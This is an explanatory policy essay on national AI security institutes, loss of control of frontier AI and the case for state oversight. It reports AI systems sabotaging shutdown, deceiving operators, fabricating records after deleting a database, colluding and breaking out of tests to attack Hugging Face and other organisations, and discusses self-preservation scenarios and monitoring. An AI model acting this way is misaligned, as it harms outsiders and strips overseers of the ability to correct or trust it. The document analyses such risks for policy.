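# National security institutes and human control of advanced AI: the case for and against state-led oversight

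## What loss of control means and what national AI institutes do

A national AI institute is a government body that tests and studies frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The UK opened the first in November 2023, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar bodies in ten other countries. Most of these institutes have no legal powers. They see a new model because its developer agrees to show it to them, and the developer decides how to respond to their findings.

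Much of the work of national AI institutes concerns what people might do with AI, such as hacking or making biological weapons. In 2026 the worry that people might lose control of the systems themselves also became prominent. On 30 November the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". Whether these institutes can help keep humans in control, and whether the law should make their tests compulsory, depends a good deal on what "control" means.

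### Loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised constraints that its operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". Under this definition, an operator has not lost control of a system that oversteps its limits but stops when someone switches it off.

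In a 2026 test at the UK institute, Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, reportedly tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to make them look harmless. According to the British newspaper Eastern Eye, nobody had specifically instructed it to do any of this. The episode came close to IST's definition of loss of control but did not meet it, because the researchers were able to halt the exercise after about an hour.

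In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly named such episodes "control incidents", which they defined as cases where one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or safeguards an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. They called events that stop short of that "near-misses". Loss of control is the extreme case, in which an incident has begun and no response works.

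The word "uninstructed" also separates loss of control from misuse, in which a person wants the harm and the system carries it out. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action as instructed if either the operator or an attacker directed it. So when an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the event is not primarily a control incident, even if it surprises the operator. Many defences against misuse, such as refusing dangerous requests or checking who holds an account, work on the user, so they do little about a system that departs from its task when no user has asked it to. Some cases are harder to classify. If an agent is told to break into a practice network and goes on to attack a stranger's server, it was instructed to hack, but not to hack that target. The agencies settle such cases by asking whether the agent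 left its mandate, which seems right but requires a clearly written mandate.

Ordinary malfunction is harder to distinguish from loss of control. When a system crashes or invents a citation, its operator corrects it or turns it off. But two of IST's seven indicators of possible loss of control look a lot like ordinary faults. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that worked in training but does harm in a new setting. The other is gradual drift in a model's behaviour while it is in use. Faults like these become loss of control only when operators can no longer correct them. The remaining five indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

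IST therefore distinguishes its indicators from the loss of control they might signal. It reports that all seven have appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products, but that there is not yet hard evidence of the potential for loss of control itself. Its warning scale starts at level 0, where nobody has observed any indicator, and rises through findings confined to the laboratory and then repeated incidents in real use. Only level 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer help, meets the definition of loss of control.

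A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would define a loss-of-control scenario more broadly, as any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, operates beyond its intended scope or meets any of several similar descriptions. The Mythos test would easily qualify, and so might many ordinary software failures if the definition is read literally. The narrow definition, by contrast, applies only when it is too late to do anything. It identifies the outcome to avoid, but the lower warning levels are needed to signal when to act.

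### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in 2013, and diplomats took it up in the United Nations talks on such weapons that began in Geneva the following year. The word "meaningful" was included because an officer can be formally in charge of a weapon but have very little control over it, for example when they approve every target a machine proposes, with seconds to decide and no way to check.

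The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more strictly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Drawing on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, they set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to operate the system at every moment. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. For example, a weapon that ought to spare surrendering soldiers fails this condition if it cannot recognise surrender and hold fire, even if someone monitors it closely. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands its capabilities and effects, and who recognises that others may rightly hold them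 responsible.

A weapon has a fairly definite job, and a frontier model does not. Nobody can list in advance all the reasons to which a general-purpose system ought to respond, which makes tracking very hard to verify from outside. For the oversight of such models, meaningful human control comes down to three working conditions, and they have to hold together:

- people know what a system can do and what it is doing;
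- they can intervene in time;
- an identifiable person or body answers for it.

The condition about answering for the system comes almost directly from tracing. The knowledge and intervention conditions replace tracking with a weaker requirement, that people notice and correct a system that has stopped responding to human reasons. They are stricter than tracking in one respect, because a system that behaves well for reasons nobody understands would fail them. That is probably the right result for oversight, because good behaviour that no one can verify gives little assurance about the next model. Burnham's guardrails overlap with these conditions. He wants AI that does what people want, where "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

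Meaningful human control can lapse well before anyone loses control of a model. For example, a company might run a model whose abilities it has never measured. The manager in charge could still shut it down, but has no reason to think of doing so. The knowledge condition for meaningful control has already failed because the company doesn't know what the model can do.

### The institutes in the UK, the US and elsewhere

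The British government set up its AI Safety Institute after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons: developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments could run tests that bear on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, an examiner can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon only if they know what kind of information would help.

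In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). He argued in a written statement to Parliament that the new name better fitted the institute's "essential remit", and that its staff did not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes his promise that its work "won't change". In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI's website still names the old department, and it puts the technical staff at over 100.

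The US institute has had three names in three years. President Biden's administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work stayed much the same, and it continued to test models for their usefulness in cyber, biological and chemical attacks. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name presumably follows from a late-September executive order that told federal agencies to write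 "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The institute signed its current agreements with developers as CAISI.

AISI has far more money than its US counterpart, with about £66 million a year against $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also puts the US budget at roughly a tenth of AISI's and calls the funding precarious. The gap is likely to grow, since the UK government's October 2026 budget added £120 million for AISI. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the same budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents. The government thus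 chose to assign intervention to a separate body from AISI, which does the testing.

Japan, Singapore and France also have their own institutes. The European Union has an AI Office, and the EU's AI Act gives it a legal mandate to evaluate frontier models.

### How an institute tests a model

The process begins with an agreement in which a developer voluntarily grants access, which it may later withdraw. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated the agreements they signed in 2024. Microsoft made a similar arrangement with AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Other governments can also take part. When the UK's AI minister confirmed in October 2026 that AISI was evaluating the latest models, the announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national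 defences against growing AI risks* (2026), said this followed work with developers "and the US Government".

Next the developer gives testers access to the model, often before release. Testers call this pre-deployment testing, but "deployment" here means release to customers or the public. By the time testing starts, the developer may already be using the model inside the company, a practice known as internal deployment.

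Developers frequently give the institute a version of the model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and an examiner who saw only refusals would learn little about what the model can do. That ability matters if a user gets around the safeguards or if the model acts without a request.

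Many of the tests are "capture the flag" exercises, a format used to train security specialists, in which the model looks for weaknesses in a simulated computer system. Others are long tasks that require many steps of reasoning. The US agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Testing also carries risk. In an AISI experiment in July 2026, some models with unrestricted internet access targeted real websites instead of the simulated ones, and the institute later acknowledged that it should have supervised that access more closely. How far such tests can show that a model will stay under control is a separate and harder question.

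The institute then reports to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards before release. NIST calls these changes "voluntary product improvements", and they are voluntary because neither institute approves or bans models. A developer may well hold a model back after a bad report, but that is the developer's decision.

How much the public learns about the results varies widely. AISI publishes some of its studies, including a comparison of the hacking abilities of closed models and open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can copy and run. The US institute has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities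 of advanced models, which is voluntary like the agreements. A month later, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the framework requires of a model or how a given model performed.

### A ladder of state powers

Proposals for stronger oversight differ mainly in how much a state may do without the developer's consent. One can arrange the options in five levels, each adding to the powers of those below it.

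| Rung | What the state can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Study AI and warn ministers or the public | Ignore the warning |
| Testing by consent | Test a model that the developer hands over | Refuse, or withdraw access later |
| Compelled access | Oblige the developer to submit a model for testing | Release the model whatever the tests find |
| Power to delay | Hold back training or release until the developer meets set conditions | Meet the conditions and go ahead |
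| Power to stop | Forbid a release, end a training run or shut down a running service | Challenge the order in court |

A testing mandate, meaning a legal duty to test a model or have it tested, falls under compelled access. Instead of testing the model itself, the state could require the developer to use an independent evaluator, a private or non-profit body separate from both company and government. Under licensing, nobody may release a model until the state has approved it. This combines the power to delay with the power to stop, because every release has to wait for approval and some never get it.

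The UK and US institutes only give advice and test models with companies' consent. For example, AISI's directors advised Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They said they were "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, as IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports, but warned that on the present course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Burnham kept to this voluntary approach in responding to the letter's warning, asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation. The US institute has the same limited role but is less secure, since Congress has not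 passed any of the bills that would give it a permanent legal basis.

Open-weight models don't fit the ladder well. An institute can test one after publication without anyone's permission, so consent hardly matters. But the power to stop a model is of little use by then, because no one can recall the copies.

Voluntary testing mostly helps meet one of the three conditions for meaningful human control, knowledge, and only while developers keep cooperating. The company keeps the means of intervening before a release. It is less clear who is accountable for the outcome, and in the US even the institute's own accountability has become less clear. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

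A state can strengthen its oversight of AI without giving the new powers to its institute. The House of Commons committee on business and science wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the strongest level of oversight powers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result.

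## The case for treating loss of control as a security matter

Companies build and run frontier models, so one might expect them to deal with the failures too. The argument for treating loss of control as a matter of national security is that companies cannot do this alone. It runs as follows:

1. Losing control of a frontier model could do very great harm.
2. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company that built it.
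3. Developers know far more than the public about what their models can do.
4. Only states have classified knowledge of threats, emergency powers and a duty to protect everyone in their territory.
5. So the state must be able to see what developers are doing and to act on it.

The conclusion leaves open which rung of the ladder of state powers "act" requires.

### Who makes the argument

Gladstone AI, a US company, made an early version of the argument in a report for the State Department, published in March 2024. The company saw two main dangers: people could turn advanced AI into a weapon, and developers could lose control of it. It thought either could, in the worst case, threaten human survival. It called for a new federal agency to license the training of the largest models. The report included a notice that it did not represent the department's views.

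The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets out the reasoning more fully in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, a paper for the Aspen Strategy Group, a US policy forum. He starts from the companies' aim of building AI that can do AI research. Training such a system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, but a developer could then run enough copies at once to match hundreds of thousands of researchers. Some experts think this could turn human-level AI into something far more capable within months or a few years.

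Bengio worries that an AI system may start to protect itself even though no one asked it to, because a system that plans ahead will do better at almost any long-term goal if nobody switches it off. It could then copy itself to other computers or try to win people over, which would make it harder to shut down. Bengio wrote this not long after September 2024, when AI agents were much weaker, and he presented it as a plausible scenario that might never happen. He wants governments to have "substantial visibility and control" over frontier development, which might come through regulation or through partnerships in which companies do their most advanced work under a secure government umbrella.

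Jim Mitre of RAND, a US research organisation, advised having plans ready for loss of control, as for a Chinese technological surprise. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that human-level AI could give one country a decisive "wonder weapon", shift the global balance of power, teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, or become an independent actor on the world stage. The race to build it could also cause instability. Loss of control falls under the problem of AI as an independent actor.

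Bengio and Mitre would probably want different policies. Mitre urged the government to look for military uses of the technology, including routes to a wonder weapon. Bengio thinks racing to beat an adversary makes a rogue system more likely. Calling loss of control a security matter therefore doesn't settle whether a government should restrain frontier development or take part in it, which is one reason some people fear state-led oversight.

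### Watching for warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) has tried to give officials a way to monitor the risk of losing control of AI. It borrows indications and warning, a method that US intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to spot preparations for an attack.

Analysts first agree on the threat and list its indicators, the signs they would expect to see if it were approaching. For loss of control, these are the seven behaviours described earlier, such as scheming and resisting shutdown. Next, analysts work out where each indicator would show up. A model that was acquiring resources without permission might make unexpected network connections, while one that had learned the wrong goal might do badly in settings unlike its training. Analysts then collect indications, which are documented cases of an indicator occurring, and compare them with the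 warning levels. When the level rises, officials carry out a response they have prepared in advance. Without prepared responses they would have to improvise, and IST has left its detailed proposals for reducing the risk to later publications.

Some of the cases that IST has collected are much stronger evidence than others. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. In experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made such sabotage less common but did not end it for every model. But IST also counts a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files of code. Human programmers introduce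 such flaws too, and it is hard to see how the flaws bring anyone closer to losing control of AI.

The method also has less evidence to draw on here than it had in the Cold War, when analysts knew from earlier wars what an army does before it attacks. Nobody has yet observed a loss of control, so nobody knows which behaviours would come before one, or whether there would be any warning. The indicators are therefore informed guesses. Listing them is still useful because it requires people to say in advance what would worry them, without having to estimate how likely the worst case is.

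### Whether a five per cent chance is enough

IST argues that if there is even a five per cent chance of the worst case, governments should make loss of control a national, human and economic security priority. It does not estimate that the chance is five per cent, and it gives no period over which to measure it.

The claim presumably rests on expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst case meant seven million deaths, about a tenth of the UK's population. A five per cent chance of that is an expected loss of 350,000 lives. Governments prepare for floods and pandemics on the basis of much smaller expected losses, so the claim seems to be a sound reason to pay attention.

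It is a weaker guide to what governments should do. A measure's benefit is the expected loss multiplied by the share of the risk it removes. If testing removed one per cent of the risk in this example, it would save 3,500 expected lives. At about £19,000 a life, that would easily justify a budget like AISI's £66 million a year. A long halt to frontier development would cost vastly more, so it would have to remove much more of the risk to be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much of the risk either measure would remove.

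The five per cent figure also matters less than it seems. AISI's budget would still look cheap in this example if the chance were 0.5 per cent. The conclusion depends mostly on the size of the harm, which is a weakness, because the same reasoning could make any danger a priority if the imagined harm were large enough. There has to be some independent reason to think the probability isn't negligible.

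Expert opinion gives some reason to treat loss of control as a security matter, though not a very strong one. Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers, in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10 per cent. These people know the technology well, but nobody has a track record of forecasting events of this kind by which to judge their estimates. Others in the industry are more concerned about misuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that loss of control worried him less than a hostile actor getting superintelligence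 first, though he called it "a very grave concern if it came to pass".

### The UK institute's letter to the prime minister

British ministers had accepted that loss of control was possible well before 2026. In a letter about the renamed AI Security Institute, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. De Zoete and Burnikell expressed the worry more urgently in their letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026, mainly because of evidence that AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research.

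The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher was directing agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. By September, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares. Anthropic had not yet seen any fully autonomous model development.

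AISI's directors also worried about partial automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. Mistakes those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. A developer could lose track of what its models are doing even while people formally approve every step, so it might lack the knowledge needed for meaningful human control long before recursive self-improvement begins. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, adds that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards.

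The research figures, however, measure activity, which can rise much faster than progress. OpenAI concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that overall progress will probably not keep up with its measures of agent use, and that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of multi-hour research tasks but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. AISI's own measurements concern a narrower skill, hacking. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling every five months or less.

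AISI's directors called themselves "highly uncertain". Inc. Russia reports them as saying that progress could slow because of a shortage of computing power or new training data, or because models have difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the directors' statistics came from the developers' own assessments. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records both consensus and disagreement among specialists about how far the automation of AI research could go.

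The directors were firmer about safeguards, writing that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This claim doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve, and a critic could refute it by producing the evidence. It does not show that the safeguards will fail. AISI's next step was also modest. It planned to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management.

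Burnham took the warning to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, on 30 November. His principles were that humans must stay in control, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good. He hoped to put these principles into an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street. The Straits Times reports that he said the outlook was not "all doom".

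As examples of present harm, Burnham told the MPs that AI had apparently helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions, forcing services offline, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators were still establishing the cause of the attack on the department. If people used AI to carry it out, as Burnham suggested, it was misuse, which strengthens the case for treating AI as a security matter but is weak evidence about whether anyone is losing control of it.

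### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is much closer to loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents when they broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the episode. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

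Those numbers don't show that 700 systems independently decided to attack, because agents that run on the same model tend to respond to a situation in the same way, and these agents were also in contact. METR's finding about motive is probably more informative. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. They had no evident ambition to escape or gain power, yet they harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test.

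The most worrying part is how long OpenAI took to discover its agents' involvement. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For about a week, OpenAI didn't know what its systems had done, and an operator can't intervene in time if it doesn't know there is something to stop. Once OpenAI knew, it moved to contain the agents. Because the company could still constrain its systems, the episode was a serious control incident but not a loss of control in the strict sense.

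Systems from two other developers, Anthropic and Meta, also hacked outside parties during tests, according to Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models breached three organisations in incidents going back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, so human error was at least part of the cause. These cases may reflect ordinary sloppy security that better-built test environments would fix. But Bengio's scenario allows for carelessness as a cause of losing control, and a careless mistake would matter much more with a system that was harder to stop.

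These incidents show that a developer's failure can harm outsiders, but it is unclear how often this happens because nobody has published the number of comparable tests that ran without trouble. The developer had also asked its agents to hack something, so the incidents are a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary office work.

IST's warning scale separates laboratory findings from incidents in real use, so it doesn't handle cases like the Hugging Face attack well, which was a laboratory test with a real victim. The attack's origin would place it at level 1, but it also caused measurable harm, which is a feature of level 4. Officials who relied on the scale would have to settle which level applied before they could decide how to respond.

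### What developers know and what states can do

The claim that developers know more than everyone else generally holds up well, although in the Hugging Face attack the victim was the first to know that something was wrong. According to Inc. Russia's report on AISI's letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Even AISI relied heavily on figures from the companies. After the attack, UK Parliament published a letter asking ministers what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

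Employees of the companies share the concern. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 of them warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, and said that competition kept each company from slowing down by itself. A developer might therefore know about a danger and still not act on it, because a rival would carry on.

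The claim about states is, as it stands, the weakest of the four premises. Classified knowledge is valuable in tests for weapons risks, but judging whether a model will escape its operator's control mostly requires understanding the model, which the private sector does better. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that companies know much more about AI safety than the government does, and that the White House's testing framework is mainly useful for giving officials early notice of what is coming.

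Governments don't acquire expertise automatically, but they can narrow that gap by hiring specialists, as the UK has done. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on several 2026 models credit Britain's AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and the US institute with finding none. AISI also works with British security agencies to identify emerging threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

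The state's emergency powers and its duty to protect the public are a stronger basis for the premise. A company can switch off its own servers, but it cannot put the emergency services on alert or order another firm to disconnect a compromised network. It also answers to its owners first. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, told The Star that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework". But that duty doesn't by itself make this a job for security agencies, since civilian regulators protect people from unsafe aircraft and medicines.

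The US has already used emergency-style powers, and the result is not altogether reassuring. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the US institute had apparently tested the Anthropic model shortly before it went offline, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders. A government can therefore have people who understand a model and people who can block it without the first group having much influence on the second, and the security argument depends on that influence.

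### If the extreme risk is speculative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise about very great harm, or at least its use in policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they classed catastrophe from misaligned AI as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero. Their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), explains why they would not accept a figure such as five per cent. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI and no adequate theory of it, so any estimate mostly reflects the feelings of the person making it.

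They also distinguish capability from power. They argue that even a very capable system can do only what people allow it to, and that people can limit its access, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down, as with other hazardous technology. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work, which would leave time to learn from failures. They recommend making society more resilient and gathering better evidence rather than imposing drastic restrictions, which could concentrate power and create new dangers.

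The 2026 incidents provide some evidence for each side. OpenAI's agents gained power over another company's systems although nobody there had chosen to adopt them, so slow adoption was no protection. But OpenAI contained the agents, and companies can learn from the failure. Much of the dispute is about whether people could recover from the first serious loss of control. Aviation became safe over decades because engineers studied crashes. Semafor observes that those who fear the worst about AI believe it is the first technology for which learning that way is too dangerous. No incident so far can settle this, because all of them have been recoverable.

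Much of the security case holds even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. Models can already do hacking work that used to need rare expertise. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) warned British businesses of this in April, well before the Hugging Face attack. A control incident can also harm outsiders even if it falls far short of catastrophe. A state therefore has reason to want incident reports, expert staff and some knowledge of what developers run internally, whatever the chance of extinction.

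Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reach a similar position from a different starting point in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They take the automation of AI research seriously but doubt that anyone can yet say how severe its risks are. They would target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and they look for measures that would have few drawbacks, or bring clear benefits, even if those risks prove unlikely. More transparency and a government better able to understand AI research meet that test. A power to halt a training run is harder to justify this way, because using it would have serious drawbacks even if the danger turned out not to be real.

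## Whether voluntary access to models is enough

Governments already get some of that knowledge without legal power, because developers agree to give them access to their models. A mandate would be hard to justify if developers already shared everything that matters. The case for one therefore depends largely on what developers share and what happens when they don't want to share it.

### The case for cooperation without compulsion

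An institute learns most from a developer that wants to help. Such a developer provides a version of the model without its safeguards, explains how the safeguards work and answers questions when a test goes wrong. A law can require a company to submit a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers candid. If a bad result can delay a release, the company's lawyers have a reason to hand over only what the statute lists. Without that threat, engineers can admit a weakness while there is still time to fix it.

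The British government has long relied on this argument. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* describes the UK institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with leading AI companies. Kyle also stressed that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians.

Agreements can also change about as fast as the technology. A statute that listed today's tests might soon require the wrong ones, and amending it could take years. US officials needed only weeks to rewrite their plans for reviewing new models in 2026. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that a draft from May envisaged up to 90 days of government access, and that the order President Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30. But flexible terms are also easy to loosen. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal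 vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead.

An institute that only advises also doesn't have to pass or fail anyone. Its testers might report that they broke a safeguard in six hours and don't know what else they would have found with more time. An engineer can use that finding, but a licensing body would have to decide whether to approve the model, and approval might reassure people more than the evidence warranted.

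AISI has a better record than the US institute at finding vulnerabilities, which gives this case some support. Neither institute has legal powers, so the law can't explain the difference, but staffing might. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff. A government that wants better tests may gain more from hiring people than from passing a law.

The claim that developers share more when nobody polices them is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it because they know little about the terms of the agreements developers have signed. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

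### The agreements and the June order

The British government has no power to enforce AISI's agreements with developers, and it wants other things from the same companies. On the day it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A minister who hopes for a company's help with growth may be slow to complain publicly if that company withholds a model.

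The US institute had similar agreements with five developers by May 2026, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel, run mainly by security officials. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set it up. The Commerce Department, which houses the US institute, has only a consulting role.

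The process begins with a classified set of tests of a model's hacking abilities. The NSA's director uses them to decide whether a model is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Under the voluntary framework, a developer can then do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
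- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still be within the framework. The period ends at the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release that PBS and others described. The government could therefore see a model more than 30 days before the public does. But if a developer never plans to release a model to anyone, there is no release date to count back from.

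The threshold is also narrow because it depends only on hacking ability. That ability matters for loss of control, since a model that can break into computers is harder to contain. But the threshold would not cover a model that deceived its operators or resisted shutdown unless it was also very capable at hacking.

Section 3(c) of the order rules out using any of this to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls Section 3(c) the order's most important clause because it rejects that idea outright.

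Still, American developers are less free than the clause suggests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not specify what the government would do if a developer declined to take part. The president keeps other powers to demand information from companies, and the Biden administration used one of them, the Defense Production Act, to make developers report on their models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how many procedures it sets up, including the NSA's tests and the review window.

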